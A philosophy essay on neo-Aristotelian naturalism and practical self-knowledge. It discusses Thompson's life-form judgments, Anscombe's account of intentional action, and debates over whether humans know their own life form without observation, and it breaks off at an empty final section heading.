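# Knowing the human life form from within: practical self-knowledge in Anscombe, Thompson and Rödl

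## What is a life form, and what standard does it set?

Neo-Aristotelian naturalism is the view in moral philosophy that a good person is good in roughly the way that an oak with strong roots or an owl with keen night sight is good, as a sound example of its kind. It began with the Oxford philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Philippa Foot in the second half of the twentieth century, and the American philosopher Michael Thompson worked out much of its logic. On this view, courage and justice belong to the human way of living, and a cowardly or unjust person has something wrong with her as a human being.

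A marine biologist knows how jellyfish live because she has watched them, dissected them and kept notes. She also knows that promises are to be kept, but she did not learn this by recording how often people kept their word, and a survey showing that most people break their promises would not change her mind. A life form is the way of living characteristic of a kind of organism, which individual members of the kind bear and may fall short of. If the naturalists are right, the biologist knows something about a life form in both cases, and in the second case the form is her own, the human one. Thompson argued that human beings know part of their own form by living it, without studying it. The German philosopher Sebastian Rödl reached a related view, and then argued that what we know in this way is not a natural species. Both arguments depend on what a life form is, and Thompson's account begins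 with jellyfish.

### The umbrella jelly

In *Apprehending Human Form* (2004), Thompson invents a species. An expert on jellyfish visits a distant reef and finds a tiny specimen with a great many mouths, stubby tentacles and a bell (the upper part of the body) so thin that it spreads over the rest like an umbrella. At first she takes it for a deformed cross jelly, a species she knows, and suspects a pollutant in the water. Then she finds that the reef is full of them, as is a second reef many miles to the south, where no such pollutant could reach. Eventually she stops thinking of them as bad cross jellies and recognizes a species new to her. She names it the umbrella jelly and starts to write a monograph.

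In the course of this work she makes judgments of five types, which Thompson letters from A to E.

| Type | Name | Schema | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Life form attribution | X is an S | This is an umbrella jelly. |
| B | Natural-historical judgment | The S is, has or does F | The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles. |
| C | Vital description | This S is, has or does G (or did, or will) | This umbrella jelly is swimming upward. |
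| D | Judgment of natural goodness or badness | This S is sound or defective, as an S, in that it is, has or does H | This umbrella jelly is defective in that it has a broken tentacle. |
| E | Judgment of natural standard | An S is sound or defective in a certain respect if it is, has or does G | An umbrella jelly is defective if it lacks a tentacle. |

The expert fills in all five schemas by observing jellies. A fern specialist would fill in the same schemas with different content, and so does a dentist, who knows that the human adult has thirty-two teeth, that this patient has thirty-one, and that the patient is therefore missing one. The dentist's knowledge of human beings also rests on observation, in this case looking into mouths.

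Most of the theory depends on the natural-historical judgment, a general statement of how a kind of organism lives. These judgments use the present tense in an unusual way. An expert describing a particular jellyfish says that it was a polyp last month and is now turning into a medusa, the free-swimming adult. When she describes the species, she says that the egg develops into a polyp and the polyp into a medusa, and she can say this at any time of year. In *The Representation of Life* (1995), an earlier essay, Thompson compares this form of judgment to the voice-over of a nature documentary. The narrator says, "The female bobcat gives birth to two to four cubs," while the film shows one mother with exactly three. If those cubs die of distemper, the film-maker can shoot the summer scenes with another family without deceiving anyone, because the film is about the species rather than those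 particular animals.

Natural-historical judgments also explain one another in terms of purpose. For example, a plant has blossoms of a certain type so that insects will come and spread its pollen. Thompson distinguishes this from the purposes people have in mind. It can be true that a man stepped behind a pillar to avoid a colleague even if she saw him anyway. But in a natural history, "the S does X in order that Y should happen" is true only if both halves are true of the species. The statement doesn't require that anyone planned the arrangement, and it isn't a hypothesis about how the arrangement evolved.

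### What most jellies do

"The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles" describes a life form, so it can be true even if most umbrella jellies, or the average one, have a different number. The same is true of how the eggs develop. A mature umbrella jelly lays hundreds of them. If it lays five hundred, and the population has stayed roughly level for generations, only one or two of those eggs reach maturity. Yet the monograph's sentence that the egg develops into a polyp and then into a medusa is still true. Thompson remarks that if even a sizable share of the eggs had developed this way, the sea would have clogged with jelly within a few generations. Anscombe had made a similar point in noting that the human being has thirty-two teeth, though this is probably not the average number.

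Natural-historical judgments also combine in a way that statements about most members of a group do not. From "the S is F" and "the S is G" it follows that the S is both F and G. But if 60 per cent of a population have one trait and 60 per cent have another, the share with both may be as low as 20 per cent. Combining many natural-historical judgments gives a true description of the species that no member has ever fitted.

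A more promising translation adds the words "in normal conditions". This works for "water is a liquid", where the conditions include room temperature. But room temperature is normal for us, and nothing about water itself makes being liquid more normal than being ice or steam. For "the bobcat breeds in spring", the conditions (a certain altitude, say, or a hormone released in late winter) are further facts about how the bobcat lives. So spelling out what is normal for bobcats adds to their natural history, which is what the translation was meant to explain.

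Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, suggested in passing that "the horse is a four-legged animal" might mean that all properly constituted horses have four legs. Here the trouble lies in "properly". It cannot mean what suits a breeder. It has to mean proper to a horse, considered just as a horse, and this sends us back to how the horse lives. Thompson therefore reverses the order of explanation. In *The Representation of Life* he starts from the plain factual statement about the kind and derives the verdict on the individual by a rule:

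From "The S is F" and "This S is not F", infer "This S is defective in that it is not F."

Put "most S's are F" in place of the first premise, and all that follows is that this S is unusual.

Thompson himself calls the rule simple-minded, and as it stands it counts too many differences as defects. The blue tit has a blue patch on its head, but a blue tit without one may feed, fly and breed as well as any other. Foot therefore counts a missing feature as a defect only where the organism needs it to carry out its life activities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains. The standard a life form sets thus comes from the part of the natural history that concerns function, and disputes are likely in borderline cases over whether a feature has a function or is decoration.

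Evidence still bears on natural-historical judgments. The expert changed her mind about the first specimen because she found many more like it. A trait's frequency can be a reason to believe a natural-historical judgment, even though the judgment is not a claim about frequency.

### Describing a single animal

For Thompson, a life form is more than a convenient summary of what a biologist finds in individual animals. He denies that she can describe each animal by itself before making general statements about "the" umbrella jelly. He draws on Anscombe's remark that to call something an acorn is to look to a wider context than the acorn itself, because oaks come from acorns and acorns from oaks.

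Suppose the expert dissects a young jelly that has never reproduced and identifies certain parts as its reproductive organs. Nothing in this animal's history connects those parts with reproduction, so she can identify them only by what such parts do in the life of the umbrella jelly. Wings are a similar case. A dragonfly's and a sparrow's have little in common as physical structures, yet both are wings, and they would be wings even if a predator had caught the animal before its first flight.

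Conversely, the same physical process can be two different life processes. An amoeba reproduces by dividing, but when a human skin cell divides by much the same steps, the division is part of a human being's growth or repair. Thompson also imagines a descendant of the sharks that feeds by filtering plankton through structures on its sides. It still chases and swallows small fish, which an observer would confidently mistake for eating, but none of their flesh reaches its blood. The swallowed fish turn into a foul brew, which the animal spews out to frighten predators.

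Even the description "it has tentacles" depends on the life form, because the expert must take the trailing strands to be parts of the animal rather than parasites, growths or waste. She therefore never starts from descriptions that are independent of the form. She learns about the individual and the kind together, and uses what she learns about each to correct her view of the other.

These examples make a strong case that the physical facts about an organism here and now do not settle what life process is going on in it. It is harder to establish that a life form, in Thompson's sense, must also be involved, because ancestry might explain some of the same facts. Thompson himself considers a case in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a physical duplicate of him. The duplicate has no ancestors and belongs to no kind, and Thompson concludes that it has no ears, brain or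 blood, and is not even alive. Many readers will count this conclusion against his argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a wider, continuing dispute in which the philosopher Tim Lewens treats life forms as useful empirical rules of thumb, while Thompson's defenders hold that without them biologists could not recognize a living thing at all.

### From roots to the will

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot named this pattern of judgment and applied it to ethics. Natural goodness is the soundness of a living thing, or of one of its parts or activities, measured by its life form. In the interview *Philippa Foot*, she told Rick Lewis that she once began a lecture by saying that moral philosophy should start with plants. Human eyes that cannot see in the dark are not defective, but an owl's would be, because owls hunt by night. A gull must be able to pick out its own chick's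 cry among thousands on a cliff, an ability humans do not need. Rivers have seasons and a course of development, much like living things, but a river cannot be defective in its own right. It can only be bad for someone's purposes, such as irrigating a field.

Natural goodness differs from doing well by other measures. Thompson notes that a dog may win first prize at a St Bernard show and be badly deformed as a dog. Natural goodness also differs from good luck. In one of Foot's examples, the swiftest deer runs ahead of the herd and falls into the hunter's trap. Lott (2018), in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, argues that the link between an animal's soundness and its benefit is still tighter than a mere tendency. The trap harms the deer because it stops the deer from running, feeding and doing the other things that make up a deer's life, and swiftness is part of what equips it for that life.

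The account extends to ethics by treating practical reason, the ability to act for reasons, as another power of a living thing. Other animals go for the good things they see, while human beings can ask whether a thing is good and act on the answer. Acting for reasons is therefore characteristic of human beings, as hunting by night is of owls, and like any characteristic activity it can go well or badly. For Foot, a vice is a defect in how someone responds to reasons, and so a defect of the will. We can hold a person responsible for a vice, but not for bad eyesight.

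Of the five types, "she acted unjustly" belongs with "this jelly has a broken tentacle". A general principle, such as that a human being has reason to keep her word, belongs with "an umbrella jelly is defective if it lacks a tentacle". Thompson thinks this explains why injustice is more serious than bad manners, since an unjust act shows that a person's will is in bad order, while a rude one breaks a convention. Foot had once denied that morality has more authority than etiquette. In a famous 1972 paper, she compared the two and argued that moral demands give reasons only to people who already care about moral ends. She later told Lewis that the paper was wrong. She thought that someone who does not care whether he gets cancer still has a reason to stop smoking, and she saw no ground for treating other people's needs differently.

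Survival and reproduction do not set the standard for human beings as they do for plants. Foot held that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but that choosing not to have them need not be. She also wrote about a farm boy from the Sudetenland who let the Nazis execute him rather than join the SS, a choice she considered rational. She explains why a disposition is good in us by pointing to what human life depends on. One of her examples, quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine, is that a stranger who finds us asleep should not think it all right to kill us or take our tools.

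This supports less of ordinary morality than it may seem to, as Thompson makes clear. In an appendix to *The Representation of Life*, he divides Foot's theory into three claims. The first and most abstract is that there could be a life form whose members reason well only if they act on considerations such as justice, and not merely on calculations about how to get what they want. The second is that the human life form is of this kind. The third is that the considerations are the familiar ones of justice, benevolence and prudence. Callicles, who argues in Plato's *Gorgias* that justice is a fraud on the strong, could accept the first two claims, since he too thinks there is a sound human will. He would reject the third because he thinks that being raised to be just cripples that will.

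Levy (2009) objects that natural goodness, even if it is a kind of goodness, can neither support a theory of practical rationality nor defend the traditional virtues. If he means that the pattern of judgment alone cannot do this, Thompson would agree. The five schemas support Foot no more than Callicles, and only knowledge of what human life is like could decide between them.

### The complaint that ethics becomes biology

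Many philosophers object at this point. The only knowledge of a life form described so far is the jellyfish expert's, which is natural science. If we know the human life form in the same way, then we should ask a careful observer of human beings whether promises bind us. If she found that human beings characteristically cheat strangers when nobody is looking, and that this plays a useful part in human life, then by Thompson's rule an honest person would be defective.

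Thompson collects several versions of the complaint. Some critics suspect a crude evolutionary ethics that infers what ought to be from what is. Others say that, on this theory, ethics loses its independence or wickedness becomes a kind of illness. David Wiggins objects to giving facts about our nature an "unconvincing speaking part". John McDowell sees a wish to give ethics an outside support that it does not need and cannot have.

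Millum (2006) argues the same point from biology. He prefers an account of function taken from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, on which a trait's function is, roughly, whatever it did for past members of the species that explains why the trait survived. He says we should follow this evolutionary account where it disagrees with Thompson's, and he concludes that judgments of natural goodness are not of the same type as moral judgments.

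Foot can answer that she never measured a human life by survival and reproduction. This removes the crudest version of the worry, but the further the human standard moves from anything a biologist would recognize, the less the examples of owls and oak trees seem to explain about it, and the more we need an account of how anyone could know what the standard is. Thompson replies that every version of the complaint assumes that human beings can learn about their own life form only by observing specimens, as the expert learned about the umbrella jelly. He thinks this assumption is false.

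## How can someone know what she is doing without observing it?

Thompson needs an example of a fact about a living thing that someone can know without observing it. Hunger would do, since nobody finds out that she is hungry by watching herself, but knowledge of one's own intentional actions matters more to him. He takes this example from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). If a friend phones and asks what you are doing, you can say "I'm writing to my landlord" without first looking at your hand or the page. Anscombe calls an agent's knowledge of what she is intentionally doing "practical knowledge". She claims that it does not rest on observation and that it helps to make the action what it is.

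### The question "Why?"

Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. She denies that an intentional action is a bodily movement plus something extra in the mind, an intention, which comes before the movement or goes along with it.

People use "Why?" to ask for several things. If a student says "I am going to fail this exam" and we ask why, she will give evidence, such as that she hasn't done the reading. If a man knocks a cup off the table and we ask why, he may give a cause, such as that something startled him. Neither of them has given a reason for acting. Anscombe identifies the "Why?" that asks for a reason for acting by the answers people give to it, because she can't define it using a notion that is part of what she wants to explain. "For no particular reason" is an answer, since it allows that there might have been a reason.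 But someone who says "I did not know I was doing that", or that the movement was involuntary, rejects the question.

Her example is a man who, when someone asks why he is ringing a bell, says he didn't know he was ringing it. Perhaps he has leaned on the button. We can still ask what made the bell ring, but we can no longer ask what he was ringing it for. A woman who answers, "I'm calling the children in to supper," could not have that purpose in ringing the bell if she were only now learning from us that she was ringing it. Her answer connects ringing the bell with something else she is doing or wants, so she must already know that she is ringing it.

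Anscombe follows a chain of such answers in a longer example. A man is moving his arm up and down to work a pump. He is working the pump to fill a house's water supply, and he is filling the supply to poison the people who live there. Each answer to the question "Why?" describes the same action more widely. "Casting a shadow on some rocks" may also be a true description of it, but if he hasn't noticed the shadow, he will reject the question of why he is casting it. People therefore know their actions under some descriptions and not under others.

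Knowledge alone does not make an action intentional. Suppose the man knows that the water will poison the household, but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. He knows that he is poisoning them, but he has given no reason for it, so under that description his action is not intentional in Anscombe's sense.

In *What am I and What am I doing?*, Wiseman takes this exchange of "Why?" and "Because" to be the key to the book. On her reading, to have the concept of intention is to be able to take part in the exchange, and people use the same ability when they plan, act and make sense of one another's behaviour. This lets Anscombe explain intention without looking for a special event in the mind.

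### The shopper and the detective

A woman who says "I'm painting the wall yellow" is talking about a wall, and it is hard to see how she could know that a wall is turning yellow without looking at it. Anscombe rejects the suggestion that the woman knows only her intention, and perhaps the movement of her arm, without observation, and learns what is happening to the wall by looking. If what I do is really only what goes on inside me, Anscombe objects, then it is luck, or "a grace of fate", when events outside match it. She thinks that when all goes well, what I do and what happens are the same thing.

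Anscombe shows how two people's thoughts can relate differently to the same facts with the example of a man who goes round the shops with a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. At the end the two lists may match word for word. The difference becomes clear when a list doesn't match what is in the basket. If the shopper's list has "butter" on it and he has bought margarine, his mistake is in what he did, and he can't put it right by changing the list. If the detective has written "butter" for the same purchase, the mistake is in his record, and he should correct it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit".

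Sometimes, however, the mistake is in the shopper's list rather than in the shopping. Anscombe remarks that if she went out in Oxford with a list that included tackle for catching sharks and came home without any, nobody would call that a mistake in performance. So the contrast with the detective holds only where the list was sensible and the shopper failed to follow it.

Anscombe uses the two lists to reintroduce the medieval idea of practical knowledge, which Thomas Aquinas described as "the cause of what it understands". Medieval philosophers contrasted it with speculative knowledge, which comes from the thing known, as the detective's record comes from the basket. *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* attributes much of the confusion about Anscombe's view to the neglect of these sources and to her readers' habit of concentrating on the seemingly simpler idea of knowledge without observation.

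When Anscombe calls the agent's knowledge the "cause" of what happens, she means that without it, what happens would not be the carrying out of an intention at all. This is more than the claim that a thought sets the agent's arm moving. The man leaning on the button and the woman calling her children may press it in the same way and make the same sound. Hers is a call to supper because she is ringing the bell in order to call them, and she could not be doing that without knowing it.

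The claim that practical knowledge is not observational is distinct from the claim that it partly constitutes the action, and neither follows simply from the other. Anscombe's example of a muscle spasm shows why. People sometimes jerk as they drop off to sleep, and she holds that they know of the jerk without observing it. Yet the jerk would have been the same if they had not known of it. Hunger is similar, since a baby can be hungry without thinking that it is hungry. Practical knowledge is supposed to be different because it constitutes the action, though only partly, since nobody can ring a bell by thought alone. Thompson needs this stronger claim too, because he hopes to show that moral knowledge helps to make human life the kind of life it is.

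### Taking the camera upstairs

In Thompson's example, a man gets up from the kitchen table with a camera and says that he is taking it upstairs to put it away. An onlooker who only saw him get up could not know where he was going, since he might be off to photograph the garden. The man knows, and he can't have worked it out from his own movements, because he has hardly moved yet. A little later the onlooker sees him at the stairs with the camera, and she also knows that he is taking it upstairs. There are "two forms of knowledge, but not two things known", because both people know about the same process.

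He could also be wrong. Thompson imagines that an abyss has opened between the man and the staircase, or that he is confused and the house he is in has no second floor. In either case he is not taking the camera upstairs, so he does not know that he is. If the abyss opens when he is halfway across the kitchen, it seems fair to say that he was taking the camera upstairs until it stopped him. But if the house has no second floor, he was never taking the camera upstairs. He was walking across the kitchen with it, falsely believing that there was an upstairs. This mistake is like the one about the shark tackle, and he should correct it as the detective would, by changing his mind to fit the facts.

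Practical knowledge therefore depends on much that the agent has learned by looking, such as where the stairs are. Anscombe accepts this. Her claim is about people who already have "knowledge or opinion about the matter" in which they act. The man knows from his familiarity with the house that he can take the camera upstairs, but this doesn't settle whether he is doing so, and he doesn't settle that by gathering more evidence.

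Anscombe's treatment of failure is less simple than Thompson's. She describes writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut, and says her knowledge would have been the same if something had gone wrong with the chalk and no words had appeared. She acknowledges that it would be a funny sort of knowledge if it was still knowledge when the thing supposedly known was not so. Thompson's view that a person who fails in this way does not know is easier to accept, but it creates another problem. As Ometto and Miltenburg (2024) explain in *The factivity of practical knowledge*, an agent who makes a mistake in performance may seem not to know what she is doing, and this threatens any account on which such knowledge is essential to intentional action.

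Many slips don't stop someone from doing what she set out to do, or from knowing that she is doing it. A driver who takes a wrong turn on the way to your house is still driving to your house, and knows it. The shopper who picks up margarine is still doing the week's shopping, and knows it, though he is wrong if he thinks he is buying butter.

### The carbon copier

The philosopher Donald Davidson offered the best-known counterexample to the idea that an agent must know what she is intentionally doing. Before photocopiers, people made duplicates by putting carbon paper between sheets and writing hard on the top one. In the passage that Shepherd and Carter (2022) quote, Davidson imagines writing heavily on a page to make ten legible copies. He does not know that he is succeeding, or even believe it with any confidence. But if he is succeeding, he is "certainly doing it intentionally". Many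 philosophers concluded that intentional action does not require knowledge.

Thompson and the philosopher Will Small reply that whether the man knows he is making ten copies depends on what he will do if the tenth sheet turns out blank. Kirley (2022) sets out their reply in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* and then argues against it. Normally the man would check the stack, take out the good copies and write again on the remaining sheets. In that case, they argue, he is making ten copies the whole time and knows it. The only thing he doesn't know is whether writing once will be enough.

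This reply relies on the difference between "he is making ten copies" and "he has made ten copies". An action can be under way even if it is never finished. The difference also helps with another objection, which Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, considers even more powerful than Davidson's, although he aims to save Anscombe's account. The objection is that while someone is acting, there is not yet any fact about whether she will succeed, so she can't know that she will. But she may not need to know this to know what she is doing.

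Suppose the man has only one chance to write on the stack. Thompson and Small grant that he does not know he is making ten copies, but they deny that he makes them intentionally. If all ten come out, he has been lucky, like someone who buys a lottery ticket in order to win and then wins.

Kirley thinks that the comparison with the lottery confuses luck with surprise. If you name a number, roll a die, and win unless your number comes up, winning is luck but hardly a surprise. A dancer with bad nerves may be astonished to get a difficult move right at her recital, yet she did it intentionally, because she knows how to do it. She may not even know that she knows how. Kirley gives the example of a pianist who has not practised for a long time, wonders whether she can still play the *Moonlight Sonata*, and may find out by playing it. In the same way, the man with one chance may have the skill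 to make ten copies at once, even though he doubts it. Kirley does not reject practical knowledge altogether, but he concludes that it can't be the ordinary kind of knowledge, which a person loses if her confidence is too low. He leaves open what other kind it might be.

This seems right about the man with one chance, provided he has the skill. His doubts don't seem to turn a skilled performance into a lucky one.

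Kirley describes an argument against Anscombe by Piñeros Glasscock that does not rely on the carbon-copying example. It assumes that a belief is not knowledge if it is only barely true. Conditions can change gradually while someone is acting, until she is no longer doing what she thinks she is doing. A millisecond before that point, her belief is still true, but only barely, and she could not tell that moment from the next. So at that moment she would be acting intentionally without knowing what she is doing. Beddor and Pavese reply that a suitably worded knowledge condition can survive this argument, and Özaltun (2022) also defends the requirement in *What is the moral of Davidson's carbon copier?*

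Thompson claims only that some knowledge of living things does not come from observation, and ordinary cases like the camera are enough to show this, even if some intentional actions do not involve knowledge. The counterexamples are a bigger problem for the claim that practical knowledge helps to constitute what is known. If a man can intentionally make ten copies without knowing that he is making them, his knowledge is not what makes the action intentional. A defender could reply that intentional action involves knowledge in the normal case, but she would then have to explain what makes a case normal.

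### What do the eyes contribute?

Anscombe gives observation a modest role, like that of the eyes in writing. With her eyes open, a person writes more neatly and keeps to the page, but she can write the same words with her eyes shut. Anscombe calls observation "merely an aid". *The Role of Observation in Practical Knowledge* (Li 2026) describes an obvious challenge. A person writing with her eyes shut still feels the pen and the paper, and it is doubtful that she could write at all if she felt nothing.

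Haddock's *Knowledge Aided by Observation* (2024) gives observation a larger role. Suppose a woman sees in a mirror someone ringing a bell, realizes that the person is herself, and concludes that she is ringing it. Her inference includes the step "that person is me". Practical knowledge involves no such step, but Haddock points out that ordinary seeing doesn't either. When I see a cat, I don't first learn that somebody sees a cat and then work out that I am that person. To do so I would have to perceive that person, and then work out who was having that perception too. So in seeing the cat I know it as something other than me, and in the same act I know myself as the one who sees it.

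Haddock thinks that "I am opening the window" expresses knowledge with the same two sides. It is knowledge of myself, which I don't get by watching myself, and it is also observational knowledge of the window. I act on the window when I open it, whereas a thing I see affects me. Haddock warns against treating the observational side as the knowledge that a bystander would have. From a bystander's knowledge I would know only that this body is moving this window, and I would again have to infer that the body was mine. His claim covers only actions on something else, such as opening windows and ringing bells, and he allows that some practical knowledge may have no observational side.

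Li accepts this general picture but thinks that Haddock has not explained how the two sides fit together, or how an agent's perception differs from a bystander's. Li turns to Jean-Paul Sartre for answers. Sartre held that when we are aware of an object we are also aware of our own awareness, without a second act of reflection. He also held that we see things from the start in terms of what to do about them. A person running late, for example, sees a tram as needing to be caught. On Li's account, someone opening a window sees it as a window to be opened, and this perception is part of her practical knowledge. Li agrees with Anscombe that the perception is not evidence from which the agent infers what she is doing, but denies that it is merely a causal condition of doing it.

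Sartre's descriptions make Haddock's view clearer, but they give Anscombe little new reason to accept it, because Li's argument takes Haddock's two-sided account as a premise. Seeing a window as to be opened is also different from knowing that I am opening it, since on a hot night I might see it that way and stay in bed. The camera example suggests a more limited role for the senses. As the man leaves the table he can see and feel the camera, and this may well be part of his knowing which camera he is carrying. But he does not learn by sight or touch that he is taking it upstairs. Even if Haddock is right that the senses contribute to such knowledge, the man and the onlooker still know the action in different ways, because only the man is carrying it out.

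## How does Thompson argue that we know our own life form from within?

The man with the camera knows one fact about one organism, himself. A natural-historical judgment is about a whole kind, and it is less obvious how anyone could know something about a kind without observing its members. In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson argues that human beings know a few things about their own kind without such observation. He first spells out the assumption he finds behind the complaint about biology as five claims, which he calls the empiricist propositions, and he denies them all.

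| Subject | Empiricist proposition | Thompson's denial |
|---|---|---|
| The concept of a life form | It is empirical: we get it from experience. | It is a priori: it does not come from experience, and it may belong to logic. |
| Concepts of particular life forms | They are always empirical. | The concept *human*, as human beings have it, is a priori. |
| Thoughts that single out one organism | They always depend on observation. | A mature human being can typically single out one organism without observation. |
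| Facts about one organism | We can know them only through observation. | We sometimes know facts about one organism without observation, including facts that could have been otherwise. |
| Facts about a life form | We can know them only through observation. | Human beings characteristically know some general facts about the human form without observing members of their kind. |

Philosophers rarely state the empiricist propositions outright, but Thompson thinks that many of them are implicit in how we think about life. Four of the five say "always" or "only", so one counterexample is enough to refute each of those. His argument for the denials goes roughly like this:

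1. To see anything as alive, we must already think of it as having some life form. So we do not get the concept of a life form by observing living things.
2. "I" refers to whoever is thinking the thought. So I can think about one organism, myself, without relying on any observation of it.
3. Thinking is something that living things do. So whoever thinks "I" has a life form.
4. Therefore "the life form I bear" refers to a life form, in my case the human one, and nothing in the phrase comes from observation.
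5. I know some facts about myself as a living thing without observation, such as that I am hungry.
6. An individual can be hungry only if hunger has a place in its life form.
7. Therefore I can know, without observing other human beings, that hunger has a place in the human life form.

### Life form as a concept of logic

The jellyfish expert needed some idea of how such a creature lives even to see that it had tentacles. If every observation of something as alive already depends on the idea of a life form, she can't have formed that idea by collecting such observations.

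Thompson also points out that his five schemas fit things as varied as turnips, tarantulas and slime molds, and would fit the creatures of another planet, even one with different laws of physics. The concept *mammal* groups animals by observable features, such as hair and milk, but turnips and tarantulas have no such features in common. Thompson therefore classes *life form* with very abstract concepts like *object*, *relation* and *process*. He knows this sounds odd. *The Representation of Life* opens with G. W. F. Hegel, whose table of logical categories includes life, and Thompson says this is one of the things about the table that scandalize modern readers.

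Shortt (2018), in *Practical Beauty*, calls concepts of this type "formal" and explains them through a dispute between Frege and Benno Kerry. Frege held that in "Silver is a horse", "Silver" stands for an object and "is a horse" for a concept, and that neither can take the other's place. Kerry's counterexample was "The concept 'horse' is a concept easily attained", where a concept seems to occupy the object's place. Frege answered that whatever occupies that place is logically an object. Children master the difference between objects and concepts when they learn to say that the ball is red, years before they could explain it. Shortt thinks we master the concept *life form* in a similar way, by learning to talk about living things. So the concept can be a priori even though it takes time to acquire.

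Biologists' own definitions of a species do draw on experience. Ernst Mayr defined a species as a group of interbreeding populations. Thompson notes that this definition doesn't fit dandelions, which don't breed, but his main point is that calling things "breeding" already describes them as alive. Thompson thinks Mayr was trying to make precise a vaguer idea that Mayr already had.

This is a good argument about the concept, but the expert on the reef still has to find out by observation which life forms there are and what they are like. Someone could also agree that we can't think about living things without this concept, yet doubt that anything in nature corresponds to it. The later steps depend on life forms being real, because they are supposed to give us knowledge of one.

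### From "I" to "human"

To think about a particular jellyfish, the expert must have some connection with it that goes back to observation. She may remember seeing it or have found its traces, or someone who saw it may have told her its name. But "I" refers to whoever is using it, so I can think about myself without first observing myself. I may need to look at my knee to know that it is wounded, but I don't need to look to know whom I mean by "I" when I say "I have a wounded knee". Anscombe later argued that "I" does not refer to anything. Thompson's argument depends on the view, held by most philosophers, that it does.

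He then combines "I" with the concept of a life form to get "the life form I bear". Nothing in the phrase comes from observation, but it refers to the human form, with its thirty-two teeth, large brain and evolutionary history. I can then use the phrase in thoughts that do depend on observation, such as that the life form I bear has several other bearers in this room.

However, a phrase can be free of empirical content and still refer to nothing, as "the present King of France" does, so perhaps I have no life form. Thompson answers that I can't raise this doubt without thinking, and that thought is a phenomenon of life "if anything is". Whether a process in an organism is breathing depends on how that kind of organism lives, and he holds that the same is true of thinking. Without the life form, he says, all that is left is "a pile of electrochemical connections".

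A follower of René Descartes would not accept this, because he is certain that he thinks but doubts that he is a living body. Thompson can reply that when the doubter says "the life form I bear", he refers to the human form anyway, just as his "I" refers to a man with a body. But to know that the phrase refers to something, the doubter has to accept that thinking is a life process, and Thompson does little to persuade him beyond comparing it with eating and breathing. The comparison also has the awkward consequence that the duplicate that lightning made in the swamp would not be thinking, even though it would talk just like Thompson.

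Thompson proposes that *human* is a simple concept that works as "I" does. He accepts that people who use the word "human" are not usually thinking anything as elaborate as "the life form I bear". The philosopher David Kaplan used the term "character" for the rule that determines what a word like "I" refers to each time someone uses it. The rule for "I" is that it refers to the thinker of the thought. Thompson suggests that *human* has a similar rule and refers to the life form that shows itself in the thought. He calls it a "first life form" concept, on the model of the first person.

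Philosophers sometimes imagine "twin humans", who live on a planet that developed independently of ours and came to be exactly like it. Thompson holds that twin humans have a different life form from ours, just as their languages are different from ours even if they match word for word. When a twin human thinks about what is human, she uses the same concept as we do but is thinking about her own form, in the same way that her "I" refers to her and not to me.

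This matters in ethics because naturalists use the concept *human*, rather than *person* or *rational being*, to say how far moral principles reach. If I judge that one has reason to keep one's promises, "one" covers everyone who has the life form that shows itself in my judgment. It therefore excludes twin humans, even though they make the same judgment in the same words. Many readers will find this hard to accept. If twin humans landed here and we could talk with them at once, we would naturally say that they spoke English, so the comparison with languages doesn't clearly support Thompson. He could say that life forms that are exactly alike are the same form, but then he would have to give up the claim that *human* stands for something that evolved on this planet.

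The example also shows a limit of the first-person concept. I cannot tell from my own thinking whether my neighbour is a human or a twin human. To find out, I would have to ask where her ancestors came from.

### Human, mammal or thinker?

A person who has the thought "the life form I bear" is also a mammal and a thinking being, so we may wonder why the phrase should refer to the human form in particular. In *Me Again*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael points out that the meaning of a word like "here" includes the sort of thing it refers to. You have to know that "here" refers to places to use it, and you need some way of telling when places are the same to judge whether "here" today is the same as "here" yesterday. In Thompson's phrase, the sort of thing referred to is a life form, so he needs a reason to deny that *mammal* and *thinker* are life forms too.

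Thompson's account suggests that *mammal* is too general to be a life form. Bats fly and whales swim, so knowing only that an animal is a mammal tells us too little about how it lives to say what it is doing at a given moment. For that we need to know how bats live, or how whales do. But "the mammal suckles its young" fits the schema for natural-historical judgments, so Thompson would have to add that a life form is the more specific kind we rely on in describing an individual.

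Thompson admits that his concept gives no sharp test for when two organisms share a life form. He again compares life forms to languages. We can't always say whether two people speak the same language, but they still need a common language for the noises they exchange to mean anything. This is a reasonable answer about borderline cases, but *mammal* is not a borderline case of *human*, and I am clearly both.

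*Thinker* is a more serious rival, because Thompson's phrase is supposed to refer to whatever makes this thought a thought. Perhaps that is reason, which intelligent creatures on other planets would also have. To resist this, Thompson has to treat thinking as he treats flying. Dragonflies and sparrows both fly, but "flier" does not name a way of living that they share. If thinking is like this, then what makes my thought a thought is the human way of living. But someone who believes that thought is the same wherever it occurs will say that reflecting on my own thinking leads me to the concept of a rational being in general, which Kantians put at the centre of ethics and naturalists wanted to replace.

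Even if the phrase "the life form I bear" refers to the human form, the person using it may know very little about that form. A woman who wakes in a strange dark room can think "it's cold here" and refer to the room without knowing where she is. Similarly, the phrase could refer to the human form simply because I have a human life, however little I know about the form. I need a further argument to know anything about the form itself.

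### From my hunger to human hunger

Thompson starts from facts that people know about themselves without observation, such as that they are hungry or in pain. He also includes people's knowledge of their own intentional actions, but as Shortt remarks, philosophers dispute this more than they dispute our knowledge of our own beliefs and desires. Hunger and pain are safer starting points, because Davidson's example of the man making carbon copies, who doesn't know whether he is succeeding, challenges only our knowledge of our intentional actions.

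Thompson next moves from the individual to the kind. A small scar on the forehead can be peculiar to one person, but he denies that hunger can be. It could not "break out in a rogue individual" whose life form has no place for it. He compares hunger to long division. Someone who has never learned any method of calculation might happen to write down all the right figures, but she would not be doing long division.

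If I am hungry, hunger must have a place in the life of my kind, so I can conclude that humans get hungry. In the same way, I can conclude that humans feel pain, think, and act on their thoughts. An investigator from Mars would have to study us to learn these things, but I can learn them by reflecting on what must be true if I am hungry or in pain. My conclusion is not a priori, because it relies on the fact that I am hungry, but I can reach it without examining any other human being.

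### Must the capacity belong to the kind?

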